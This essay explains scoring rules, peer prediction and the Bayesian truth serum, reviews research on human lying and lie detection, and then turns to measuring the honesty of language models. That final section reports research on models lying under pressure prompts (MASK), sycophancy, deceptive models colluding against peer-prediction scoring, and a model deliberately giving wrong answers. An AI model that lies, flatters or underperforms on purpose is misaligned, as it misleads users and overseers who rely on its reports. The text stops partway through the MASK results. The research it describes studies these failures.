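A driver asks a mechanic how likely his brakes are to fail next month's official inspection. She states a probability *q*, and they agree that he will deduct a penalty from her fee once he has the result. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the brakes fail and *q*² if they pass. This is called the quadratic rule, or Brier rule.

Let *p* be the probability of failure that she actually believes. Her expected penalty is:

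*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what she says. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected loss by stating the probability she believes. A payment rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

If she believes 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 1.0. Without the squares, the penalty would be 1 − *q* for a failure and *q* for a pass. She would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1.0, so she would claim to be certain. Another proper rule scores the speaker by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since someone who says 1.0 and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

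The quadratic rule fails if the mechanic gains enough elsewhere by exaggerating. In the example, saying 1.0 instead of her honest answer adds 0.09 to her expected penalty, so she will say 1.0 if it brings in repair work worth more than that. The driver can raise this threshold to 0.18 by doubling the penalties. But if her gain rises smoothly with *q*, even a small gain will lead her to exaggerate a little. If each extra 0.1 of stated probability is worth 0.01 to her, she does best to say 0.75, which is 0.05 too high. The driver could subtract 0.05 from her answer, but only if he knew what she stood to gain.

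The proof also assumes that the mechanic cares only about her average penalty. If she answers 0.5, her penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so if she dislikes risk, she may move her answer towards 0.5.

The rule also gives her a reason to look carefully. If she could learn for certain whether the brakes will fail by taking the wheel off, her expected penalty would drop from 0.21 to zero, so she will do it if she minds the trouble less than a penalty of 0.21.

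### Paying for a good prediction of someone else's report

Nobody can check whether a customer was really satisfied with a garage. A questioner who uses *peer prediction* pays her according to how well her review predicts another customer's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for settings such as online reviews and academic refereeing.

Suppose that half of all garages satisfy 90% of their customers, and the other half satisfy 50%. A satisfied customer should put the probability that the next customer will be satisfied at 0.76, and a dissatisfied customer should put it at 0.57. If a review website simply paid people for agreeing, the dissatisfied customer would do better to lie, because the next customer is still more likely than not to be satisfied.

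Under peer prediction, the website instead treats each review as a forecast of whether the next customer will say "satisfied". It turns "satisfied" into a forecast of 0.76 and "dissatisfied" into a forecast of 0.57. The website then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. A dissatisfied customer who claims to be satisfied submits 0.76 when she believes 0.57. Under the quadratic rule, this raises her expected penalty by the square of the difference, or about 0.036.

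Her calculation assumes that the next customer will be honest. When the questioner can check the facts, honesty is the best strategy whatever anyone else does, but here it is only an equilibrium, because it is best only if the others are honest too. Another equilibrium is for all customers to say "satisfied" regardless of their experience. Their reviews are then worthless, but each has a penalty of only about 0.06, compared with an average of 0.20 when they are all honest.

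The website also has to know how common good and bad garages are and how many customers each kind satisfies, and the customers must hold the same views. A customer who has heard bad things about this garage from a friend would make a different forecast from the one the website attributes to her. In the version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), no customer has to fund the payment to the person trying to predict her report. If she did, she could save money by making her report hard to predict.

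### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives her own answer and estimates what percentage of people will give each possible answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the questioner doesn't need to know what respondents expect of each other.

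Let *x*ₖ be the share of respondents who give answer *k*, and *y*ₖ the average predicted share. (The average is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms.) A respondent who gives answer *k* and predicts shares *z*ⱼ for the possible answers *j* earns:

log(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*z*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ)

The first part is her *information score*. If 30% of people give an answer that was predicted to get 20%, each of them earns log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the other 70% give an answer that was predicted to get 80%, each of them loses about 0.13. The second part is her *prediction score*, which reaches its maximum of zero when her predictions match the actual shares.

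Honesty can pay because people's own experience is evidence about other people. Suppose a researcher asks mechanics whether they have ever recommended a repair they knew a car didn't need. All of them initially think that the share who have is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. A mechanic who has done it will take her own case as a sign that it is common, and expect 50%. One who hasn't will expect 33%. If a large group of mechanics answers honestly, the information scores are:

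| Share who have done it | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A guilty mechanic thinks there is a 75% chance that the true share is 60%, so she expects to earn 0.11 by honestly saying "yes" and to lose 0.19 by saying "no". An innocent mechanic thinks the chance is only one in three, so she expects to earn 0.05 by honestly saying "no" and to lose 0.28 by saying "yes".

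The guilty mechanic must reason from the same starting point as everyone else. If she were convinced that only 20% of mechanics did this, she would expect to earn more by denying it. The group must also be large, so that one person's answer hardly changes the shares. How large depends on the respondents' expectations, which the researcher doesn't know.

Prelec's method has uninformative equilibria too. If everyone says "no" and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero. Scores always add up to zero, so the group loses nothing by agreeing to do this. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, show that no shared rule for choosing answers can achieve a higher average information score than honesty. But if everyone states the opposite of the truth, the average is exactly the same, so the questioner needs some other reason to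 think that people who say "yes" mean it.

### Would psychologists admit to bad practice?

A team that included Prelec tested the truth serum by e-mailing an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities. The survey asked about ten questionable research practices, from leaving out some of a study's measurements to falsifying data, and 2,155 psychologists responded. Each response earned a donation to charity. For one group, the size of the donation depended on the respondent's truth serum score. The researchers told this group that truthful answers would increase the donation and gave them a link to Prelec's paper, but did not explain the formula.

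| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a finding were statistically clear after a correction for testing ten practices at once. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but they were so rare to begin with that the increase could be due to chance. The incentive tended to raise admissions more for practices that respondents found harder to defend, though this pattern was weaker without the question about falsifying data. It hardly changed people's estimates of how common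 each practice was among their colleagues. Both results would make sense if the incentive reduces false denials, since respondents had more reason to lie about practices that were harder to defend, and less reason to lie about their colleagues than about themselves.

The researchers had no independent record of what the psychologists had done, so they couldn't confirm that the extra admissions were true. The experiment also didn't show that the formula itself made people honest. Respondents had to trust the researchers' claim that honest answers would be rewarded, and a similar promise backed by a different formula might have worked as well.

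The choice of answers that a survey offers may affect admissions more than the incentive does. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, those who could answer only yes or no admitted to an average of 3.8 out of 25 practices. Those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0, about 60% more. Apparently, some people in the yes-or-no group who had done something once felt able to answer "no". The incentive in the main survey raised the average admission rate, excluding admissions of falsifying data, only from 33.0% to 36.6%.

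The main survey also estimated what respondents had done from their answers about other people. Psychologists guessed what share of their colleagues had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. Dividing the actual admission rate by the guessed admission rate gives another estimate of how common the practice is. For falsifying data, combining these figures gave an estimate of 9%, more than five times the 1.7% who admitted it. Most of that difference comes from psychologists' guesses about each other, which may be wrong.

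A researcher can test honesty more directly by asking questions whose answers are already known. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) mainly asked people whether they recognised things. With this kind of question, the researcher can include an invented name that nobody could recognise.

### Scoring and training language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they ask a model a question they can't answer themselves. They can ask another model to judge the answer, but a capable model may be able to fool a weaker judge. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer prediction instead. They scored one model's answer by how much it helped a second model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer. If the expert gives the third model's answer a probability of 10% beforehand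 and 25% after reading the first model's answer, the first model scores log 2.5, or about 0.92.

In their main training experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and the scoring didn't use the correct answers. However, the answers for scoring came from four copies of a model, only one of which was instructed to deceive.

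Qiu and colleagues also compared pairs of identical models, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. The honest one scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models, where chance would give 50%. Small experts often worked better than large ones, perhaps because an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely more on the answer it is shown. But there were exceptions, including one of the best results, which came from an expert with 7 billion parameters scoring models with 1.5 billion.

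The scores correlated weakly at best with whether individual answers were correct, with correlations ranging from −0.16 to 0.19. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a simple right-or-wrong measure tend to be low, but that can't explain why some were negative. When they compared average scores with average accuracy across subjects, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

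Peer prediction also depends on whether the other participants are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of them were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say that preventing collusion needs further research.

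Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user instead of giving the answer its own knowledge best supports. For each true-or-false question, they had one model generate 64 answers, each with a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored each answer as if it came from a separate respondent and used the scores to train the model.

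Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when the user expressed an opinion. After training, this fell to 4%, and the model's accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers in the same way gave similar results. But training hardly changed the results on this test for three of the five models that Mytsyk and colleagues trained. In longer conversations with repeated pressure, all five kept their answers for longer after training, though the improvement was statistically clear for only three.

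The theory may not explain these results. The prediction score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, yet training on that score alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as training on the full formula, and Mytsyk and colleagues could not explain why. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups didn't reduce sycophancy at all, while another method with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, so some of these differences may be chance. Even if honest answers earn the highest reward, training on that reward might not produce an honest model.

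*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) discourages uninformative answers by rewarding models for how closely their answers vary together over several questions. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, half the correct answers are "yes", and the models' errors are independent. They both say "yes" to 34% of questions, both say "no" to 34%, and disagree on the rest, 16% each way. The reward depends on 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16, which is 0.09. If one model always said "yes", this figure would be zero, so ignoring the questions would earn it nothing. If one model reversed all its answers, the figure would be −0.09, but the method squares it, so reversed answers earn as much as honest ones.

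### Honest mistakes

None of these methods can distinguish an honest report of a fact from an honest report of a shared mistake. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their training would preserve any errors in a model's beliefs. They also cite a 2026 warning that polling language models doesn't reliably improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the models share. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of some small language models confidently agreed on false claims after exchanging views.

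People's predictions of how others will answer can sometimes reveal that the majority is mistaken. Suppose that 40% of mechanics know that a manufacturer has changed its advice on brake pads, and 60% have never heard of the change. The informed mechanics know that many others are out of date, so they predict that 30% of mechanics will give the new advice. The uninformed predict 10%. The average prediction is 18%, well below the 40% who actually give it. Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that a questioner should choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, which in this case is the new advice. The method works only if some respondents know the truth and expect to be outnumbered.

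A mechanic who honestly but wrongly believes that each of 100 cars has a 0.7 chance of failing inspection will still expect the lowest penalty under the quadratic rule if she says 0.7. If only 40 fail, her average penalty is 0.33, but it would have been 0.24 if she had said 0.4. She and the driver can both learn from the results that she overestimates the risk. If nobody could inspect the cars, and the other mechanics had learned from the same faulty manual, her answers would still predict theirs, and peer prediction could pay her as much as if they were all correct.

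## How honest are people, and how well do listeners spot lies?

Scoring rules and peer prediction pay people to be honest, but most speakers get no such payment. A questioner has to rely on how honest people are without it and on his own ability to spot lies. Psychologists and economists have measured both.

### A few people tell most of the lies

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. They counted any intentional attempt to mislead, including white lies and truths with essential details left out. The average was 1.65 lies, within the range of earlier diary studies. But 59.9% of respondents reported no lies, and 5.3% told half of all the lies reported.

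If heavy liars get caught for the same share of their lies as everyone else, catching a stranger in a lie raises the chance that the stranger is one of the 5.3% who lie heavily from about 5% to 50%. Some of that 5.3% may only have been having a bad day, though. HealthDay's *Liar liar chronic fibbers are rare study reveals* describes a longer study, in which about 630 people kept diaries of their lies for three months. Three-quarters consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. Stable differences between people accounted for roughly 58% of the variation in lying, and good and bad days for the rest.

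Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, reanalysed a survey of 2,980 British adults, who reported an average of 1.66 white lies and 0.41 big lies a day. To identify prolific liars, they removed the heaviest liars until the variance of the remaining people's daily lie counts roughly equalled the mean, as it would if everyone lied at random at the same low rate. This put the boundary at five lies a day. The 9.7% of people who told at least five averaged 9.2, against 1.3 for everyone else, so they told about 43% of all the lies.

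These figures depend on people honestly reporting how often they lie. Serota and Levine cite a Dutch study in which some respondents later rolled a die in private and could gain by misreporting the result. Those who had admitted to more lies tended to report higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39. The admissions are therefore somewhat related to actual dishonesty, but the totals could still be too low.

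To estimate *s*, the chance that a speaker says what she believes, a driver needs to know the share of the speaker's statements that are lies, not how many lies she tells in a day. In the three-month study, lies made up 7% of all communication, and almost 90% of them were little white lies. But rates differ greatly between situations. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants lie in 28% to 75% of job interviews. The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a mechanic lies when her answer could bring in work.

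### Honesty when a lie pays

Economists can measure lying in a group without identifying individual liars. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives more money for some numbers than for others. If the payment rises with the number, honest reports should average 3.5, and people who cared only about money would all report a six.

Across 90 experiments of this type, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the die example, that means an average report of about 4.1. The same average could result from a quarter of the participants claiming a six whatever they rolled while the rest were honest, or from a larger number exaggerating a little. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, which covers 565 studies, also found that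 dishonesty varies with age and gender.

In these die-roll experiments, raising the payments as much as 500-fold did not make people much less honest. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone lies when it pays and nobody can find out. It is much weaker evidence about a defendant facing prison or a company hiding a dangerous fault, because even the largest prizes were tiny by comparison. A false report took money only from the experimenter, and participants didn't have to weigh their honesty against a job or a friend's freedom.

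### Watching for signs of lying

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short messages, usually on video, half of which were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment.

People judging whether a speaker was lying were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of true statements but caught only 48% of lies. The best-performing group averaged 73%, and chance accounts for much of the difference between groups. Judges whose jobs should have made them expert at detecting lies did no better than others. Having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from 52% to 56%.

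Most of the information useful for spotting lies seems to be in what people say. Judges who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who had both video and sound. Judges also did better with written transcripts than with silent video.

A speaker's appearance can count against her when she is honest. Viewers of silent videos rated 54% of speakers as truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% when they did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as tormented by guilt. But an honest witness who is desperate for the jury to believe her may also look tormented, and a liar who thinks her lie is justified may look calm.

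People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which examines both explanations, reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Listeners who do this will tend to mistake an honest but muddled witness for a liar. But knowing the right signs would help only to a limited extent, since even the best combination of known signs would probably classify no more than 70% of statements correctly.

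In the replication study *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people which signs of lying they believed in, then had them judge whether personal stories were true or false. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs were slightly better at recognising true stories, but no better at recognising lies.

### What a judgement of "lying" is worth

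In most of these experiments, half the statements are lies. Suppose instead that one statement in ten is a lie, and that listeners judge as they did in the laboratory. Of 1,000 statements:

- 100 are lies, and listeners call 48 of them lies.
- 900 are true, and listeners call 348 of them lies.

When a listener thinks someone is lying, he therefore has only a 12% chance of being right, barely more than the 10% he could have assumed without looking at the speaker. His judgement has a likelihood ratio of 1.23. He would judge about 60% of all statements correctly, compared with about 90% if he believed everything.

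This calculation assumes that people would mistake the same share of true statements for lies if lies were rare. Experiments with equal numbers of true statements and lies can't establish this. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to this equal split.

### Do people believe by default?

Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, set out *truth-default theory* (Levine, 2014), according to which people passively presume that others are basically honest and rarely ask themselves whether a speaker is lying. He thinks this presumption benefits both the individual and the species, because most statements are honest and presuming so makes communication efficient. People drop the presumption only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else.

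On this theory, a driver whose mechanic says his brakes are worn starts thinking about what to do, without considering whether the mechanic might be lying. If he then notices a poster promising staff a bonus for every brake job, he may start to wonder whether the mechanic told the truth. Laboratory studies probably understate this tendency to believe, because experimenters ask people to look for lies, which already raises the possibility of lying.

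Levine says that researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims. But a rival account, from Street, also predicts that people tend to judge statements true. Street argues that people adapt their judgements to the information they have. Because a speaker's behaviour reveals so little, listeners rely on context, including how often people in that situation tell the truth. On this account, the driver believes the mechanic because he thinks most mechanics are honest, and he would disbelieve her if he thought most were dishonest.

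*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) identifies where Levine's and Street's accounts differ. In Street's, people weigh evidence in the same way whether they end up believing or disbelieving a speaker. In Levine's, people need a trigger to conclude that someone is lying, but not to believe them. Experiments that distinguish the two accounts are hard to design, because a belief that most mechanics are crooks could be evidence to weigh in Street's account and a trigger in Levine's.

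A trusting personality doesn't seem to explain the tendency to believe. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that more trusting people judge more statements to be true.

A more fundamental objection comes from research on *epistemic vigilance*, the ability to guard against false information from others. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and several colleagues argued that people would have stopped listening to each other if speakers could easily deceive them. Listeners must therefore have ways to filter what they hear. They can judge how well informed and well-meaning the speaker is, and they can check whether her statement fits with what they already believe. Sperber and his colleagues think people do this in the background all the time, so even those who seem to trust blindly are ready to stop trusting.

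The experiments by Collins and colleagues fit this view, since participants trusted a source less after she made an implausible claim, even though nobody had asked them to assess her. But Levine's theory also needs something like vigilance, because a listener can't react to a contradiction unless he notices it. According to Jellema, the philosopher Paul Thagard similarly thinks people accept testimony unless it conflicts with their beliefs, and only then compare explanations of why the speaker said it. Jellema warns that judges and jurors also tend to believe witnesses by default, which regularly leads to judicial errors.

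### Making liars and truth-tellers answer differently

If liars and truth-tellers behave alike, a questioner can try asking questions that they will answer differently.

Suppose that money disappears from a shop's storeroom and the manager knows from the electronic lock that an employee's card opened the door at nine that evening. If the manager begins by saying so, a guilty employee can reply that she went in to fetch some paper. He does better to hold back the evidence and proceed in stages:

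1. He asks her to describe her whole evening.
2. He asks about innocent explanations, such as whether she needed anything from the storeroom or lent anyone her card.
3. Once she has committed herself, he reveals the record from the lock.

An innocent employee has no reason to hide her visit and will probably mention it. A guilty one is likely to leave it out or deny it, and so contradict the record. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees interviewed people about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned this method judged 85% of the people correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not. If these rates applied equally to lies and truths, and one statement in ten were a lie, a judgement of "lying" would be right 39% of the time with the method and 12% without it.

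The method requires evidence that the suspect doesn't know about, because a guilty employee who remembers that the lock keeps records will admit the visit. It can also fail when an innocent employee has forgotten the visit and so contradicts the record.

A questioner with no evidence can ask for details he could check, such as the names of people who were there or a card payment. A liar wants to sound convincing, but every checkable detail she invents could expose her. In a pilot experiment with 39 people, some judged whether statements were deceptive, and their ratings of true and false statements differed by only 0.10 standard deviations. The others judged how verifiable the same statements were, and their ratings separated truths from lies better.

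BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* reports a survey in which 72% of experts agreed that liars give fewer details than truth-tellers. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies deception, told the magazine that the most common misconception is that non-verbal lie detection works.

But the research on specific verbal signs has its own problems. One supposed sign of honesty is a "complication", an incident that made things harder than necessary, such as a missed train. Someone has to decide which parts of a statement count as complications. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025), a review of studies of this sign, warns that these decisions leave researchers enough freedom to produce false positives. If they try several ways of counting and report the one that best separates liars from truth-tellers, the sign can look useful by chance alone.

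The *concealed information test* checks whether a suspect has knowledge that only a guilty person should have. Suppose a burglar stole a watch, and the police have kept this secret. An examiner asks whether the stolen item was a ring, a camera, a watch, a laptop or a coin, and measures how much the suspect sweats after each word. An innocent suspect has no reason to react more strongly to "watch" than to the others. If the examiner asks six such questions, each with five equally plausible answers, the chance that an innocent suspect reacts most strongly to the correct answer every time is about 1 in 15,600.

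A 2014 meta-analysis by Ewout Meijer and colleagues found an average *d* of 1.55 for measurements of sweating in this test, whereas Bond and DePaulo found about 0.40 for people judging lies unaided. But most of the evidence comes from staged crimes, in which participants had just handled the stolen object and nobody else knew what it was. Real burglars may not remember what they took, and innocent people may have read about it in a newspaper. The test also can't show how someone came to know a detail, only that she recognises it.

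### Honest witnesses who are wrong

None of these methods helps with a witness who sincerely believes something false. In 1998, the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published experiments in which 352 people watched a security video and then identified someone in a set of photographs as the gunman. All 352 were wrong, because the gunman was not in any of the photographs.

The experimenter then told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." These witnesses later remembered being more certain when they made their choice, and having a better view of the gunman, than witnesses who heard no comment. They were not lying, so a jury looking for signs of dishonesty would have found none. Their confidence came partly from the experimenter's comment, and a police officer could easily have the same effect with a casual remark.

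Asking witnesses to say how certain they were, before giving them feedback, reduced the effect but did not remove it. In 2017, Wells and another psychologist, John Wixted, concluded from a review of the research that a witness's confidence is good evidence of accuracy if the police run the identification fairly and record her confidence immediately. A court should therefore find out how sure the witness was when she first chose, since by the trial she may sincerely misremember how sure she was.

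### Must listeners watch for lies?

Elizabeth Fricker holds that a listener should watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, but this seems to require an ability that people lack. The philosophers Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber have both used research on lie detection to argue against her view. They think testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that monitoring adds very little. If one statement in ten is a lie and a listener accepts only what seems honest to him, 91% of the statements he accepts will be true, compared with 90% if he accepted everything. He will also reject more than a third of the true statements.

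Suspicion doesn't make listeners much better at telling lies from truths. In most experiments, suspicious listeners catch more lies but also reject more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Sperber replied to Michaelian that speakers are honest *because* listeners are vigilant. A mechanic may know that her customer can't read her face, but also that he could later find out that the brake pads she called worn were sound, and tell his neighbours. Hermon (2011), in *Truth Is Expendable*, draws on research on animal and human signals to make the related point that signals that are easy to produce stay valuable only if something enforces honesty. He recommends that listeners consider the speaker's motives, and counts a lack of enforcement as a good reason to think testimony unreliable.

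Sperber's reply can explain why people are generally honest, but it doesn't show that each listener has to be vigilant. A driver who never checks anything may still get honest answers at a garage if its other customers check. He is taking advantage of their effort, and he would be in trouble if none of them checked either.

Hermon also doubts that listeners can rely on honesty. He argues that people often accept and repeat claims to belong to a group, whether or not the claims are accurate. If so, believing what people say would be prudent, but it would not be a rational way to find out the truth. The low rates of lying reported in diaries don't refute this argument, because people who share their group's beliefs can repeat them sincerely.

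The experiments are strong evidence against a duty to study a speaker's face and manner, but much weaker evidence against a duty to consider her motives or compare her story with other facts, because judges in a typical study had less than a minute with a stranger and nothing to check. A driver who is bad at spotting liars can still meet the second duty by asking how the garage pays its mechanics and having someone else measure the brake pads.

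## How can an AI's honesty be measured apart from its accuracy?

Many drivers would now describe a grinding noise to a language model before going to a garage. If the model replies that the brake pads are probably worn, the driver can try Harman's two inferences again, first that the model believes this and then that the pads are in fact worn. He can't study the model's face, but faces reveal little anyway. The new difficulty is that a program may not believe anything, and may not be telling him anything either.

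### Does a language model have beliefs to report?

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite scholars who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as people do. On this view, a model's answer is like a thermometer reading, and a user needs to know only how often such answers are right. Marchal and colleagues don't settle the question, but they point out that, on some theories of knowledge, a system's output can be justified if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not the system understands anything.

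A model's track record is a good guide to its future accuracy only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a chain of garages puts the model on its website and instructs it to promote brake jobs. The model has the same information about brakes as before, but its answers may get worse. So even someone who thinks models have no beliefs has a reason to distinguish the information in a model from the answers it gives.

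Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by using a modest notion of belief, in which a model believes whatever it consistently treats as true across contexts. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so the word "belief" fits them better. Whether this is belief in the full sense is still disputed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list as an open question whether the leading models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

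Philosophers also disagree about whether a model can assert anything. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people already treat AI output as testimony. Users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated by evasive answers, and nobody does this with a thermometer. In Craig's terms, users treat the model as an informant. Petruzella's evidence is everyday observation and how companies design chatbots, and he accepts that some expert users treat the output purely as data.

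Petruzella's observation shows why the driver should care about the model's honesty. He assumes its answer is its best estimate of the condition of his brakes, so he will be misled if the model has information that points the other way. The observation doesn't settle what the model is, since drivers also argue with satnavs.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it, so the second half conflicts with what she implied by asserting the first. Anyone who understands assertion should notice that this conflict disappears if she is only reading the words from a worksheet.

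Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models notice Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting something while denying that you believe it. They took 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and completed each in three ways: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted "but that's okay" most often, "but I don't believe that" less often and "but it isn't" least often. People rank them in the same order.

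In another version, a teacher asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing before answering, and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models' answers depended on how Robin was using the words as well as on the words themselves.

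Zheng and colleagues then looked at how the models reached these judgements. They described 12 situations and asked what Robin would be likely to say in each. Separately, they gave the models a sentence and asked which situation she was likely to be in. In one situation, Robin has checked that the gate is closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. Seven of the models predicted that she would say it was open, and ruled out her saying "It is closed, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence, the same seven answered that she could be in this situation. A listener who inferred Robin's beliefs by considering what she would say in each situation would not contradict himself like this.

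When the models reasoned in writing about Moore's sentence without context, 70% of their chains of reasoning rejected it by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The models were judging Robin's sincerity, not their own. A model could judge Robin by the rule that speakers should believe what they assert and still break that rule itself.

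### Why a test of correct answers cannot measure honesty

Most tests of language models count correct answers. With yes-or-no questions, the result is the model's reliability, *r*, which can't distinguish Nina, the dishonest expert, from Vera, the honest mechanic with poor judgement, however many questions are asked. An ordinary quiz gives a model little reason to give anything but its best answer, so its honesty, *s*, is close to 1 and the score measures only its competence, *c*. A larger model that has learned more facts will score higher without being any more honest.

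Ren and colleagues say that developers often mistake accuracy for honesty. Their example is a 2023 report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its honesty tests as checking whether models gave accurate and factual information. They also discuss TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores on it first fell as models got larger, because the larger models repeated the misconceptions more often, and then rose with still larger models. Neither change shows that the models became less or more honest.

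A low score can also mislead. Researchers at Anthropic describe a setting in which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions if the prompt implies that the user intends to misuse the answer. An examiner who counted only correct answers would conclude that the model didn't know the subject.

### How MASK separates the two

Ren and colleagues built a test called MASK, short for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge". It checks whether a model states something in one conversation and shows in another that it doesn't believe it, which are the two halves of Moore's sentence.

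Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check. One is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then proceeds in four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, which creates a reason to say something false. For the poverty rate, we can imagine a prompt that makes the model a press officer for a politician who boasts of having almost abolished poverty, and asks it for a statement on the 2020 figure.
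2. In separate conversations without any pressure, they ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers fit together.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, records what each reply commits the first model to. "All scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, while "some people say" does not.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the fact to measure accuracy.

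The possible results for the poverty rate are:

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | "Estimates vary" | Evasive | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | Any | No belief | No belief |

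The first four rows match the four cases of the mechanic. In the fourth, the model makes a true statement that MASK counts as a lie, like the one Ibbieta told when he sent the guards to the cemetery.

### What the models did

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, which lied on between 13% and 63% of the examples. Four of them show the range:

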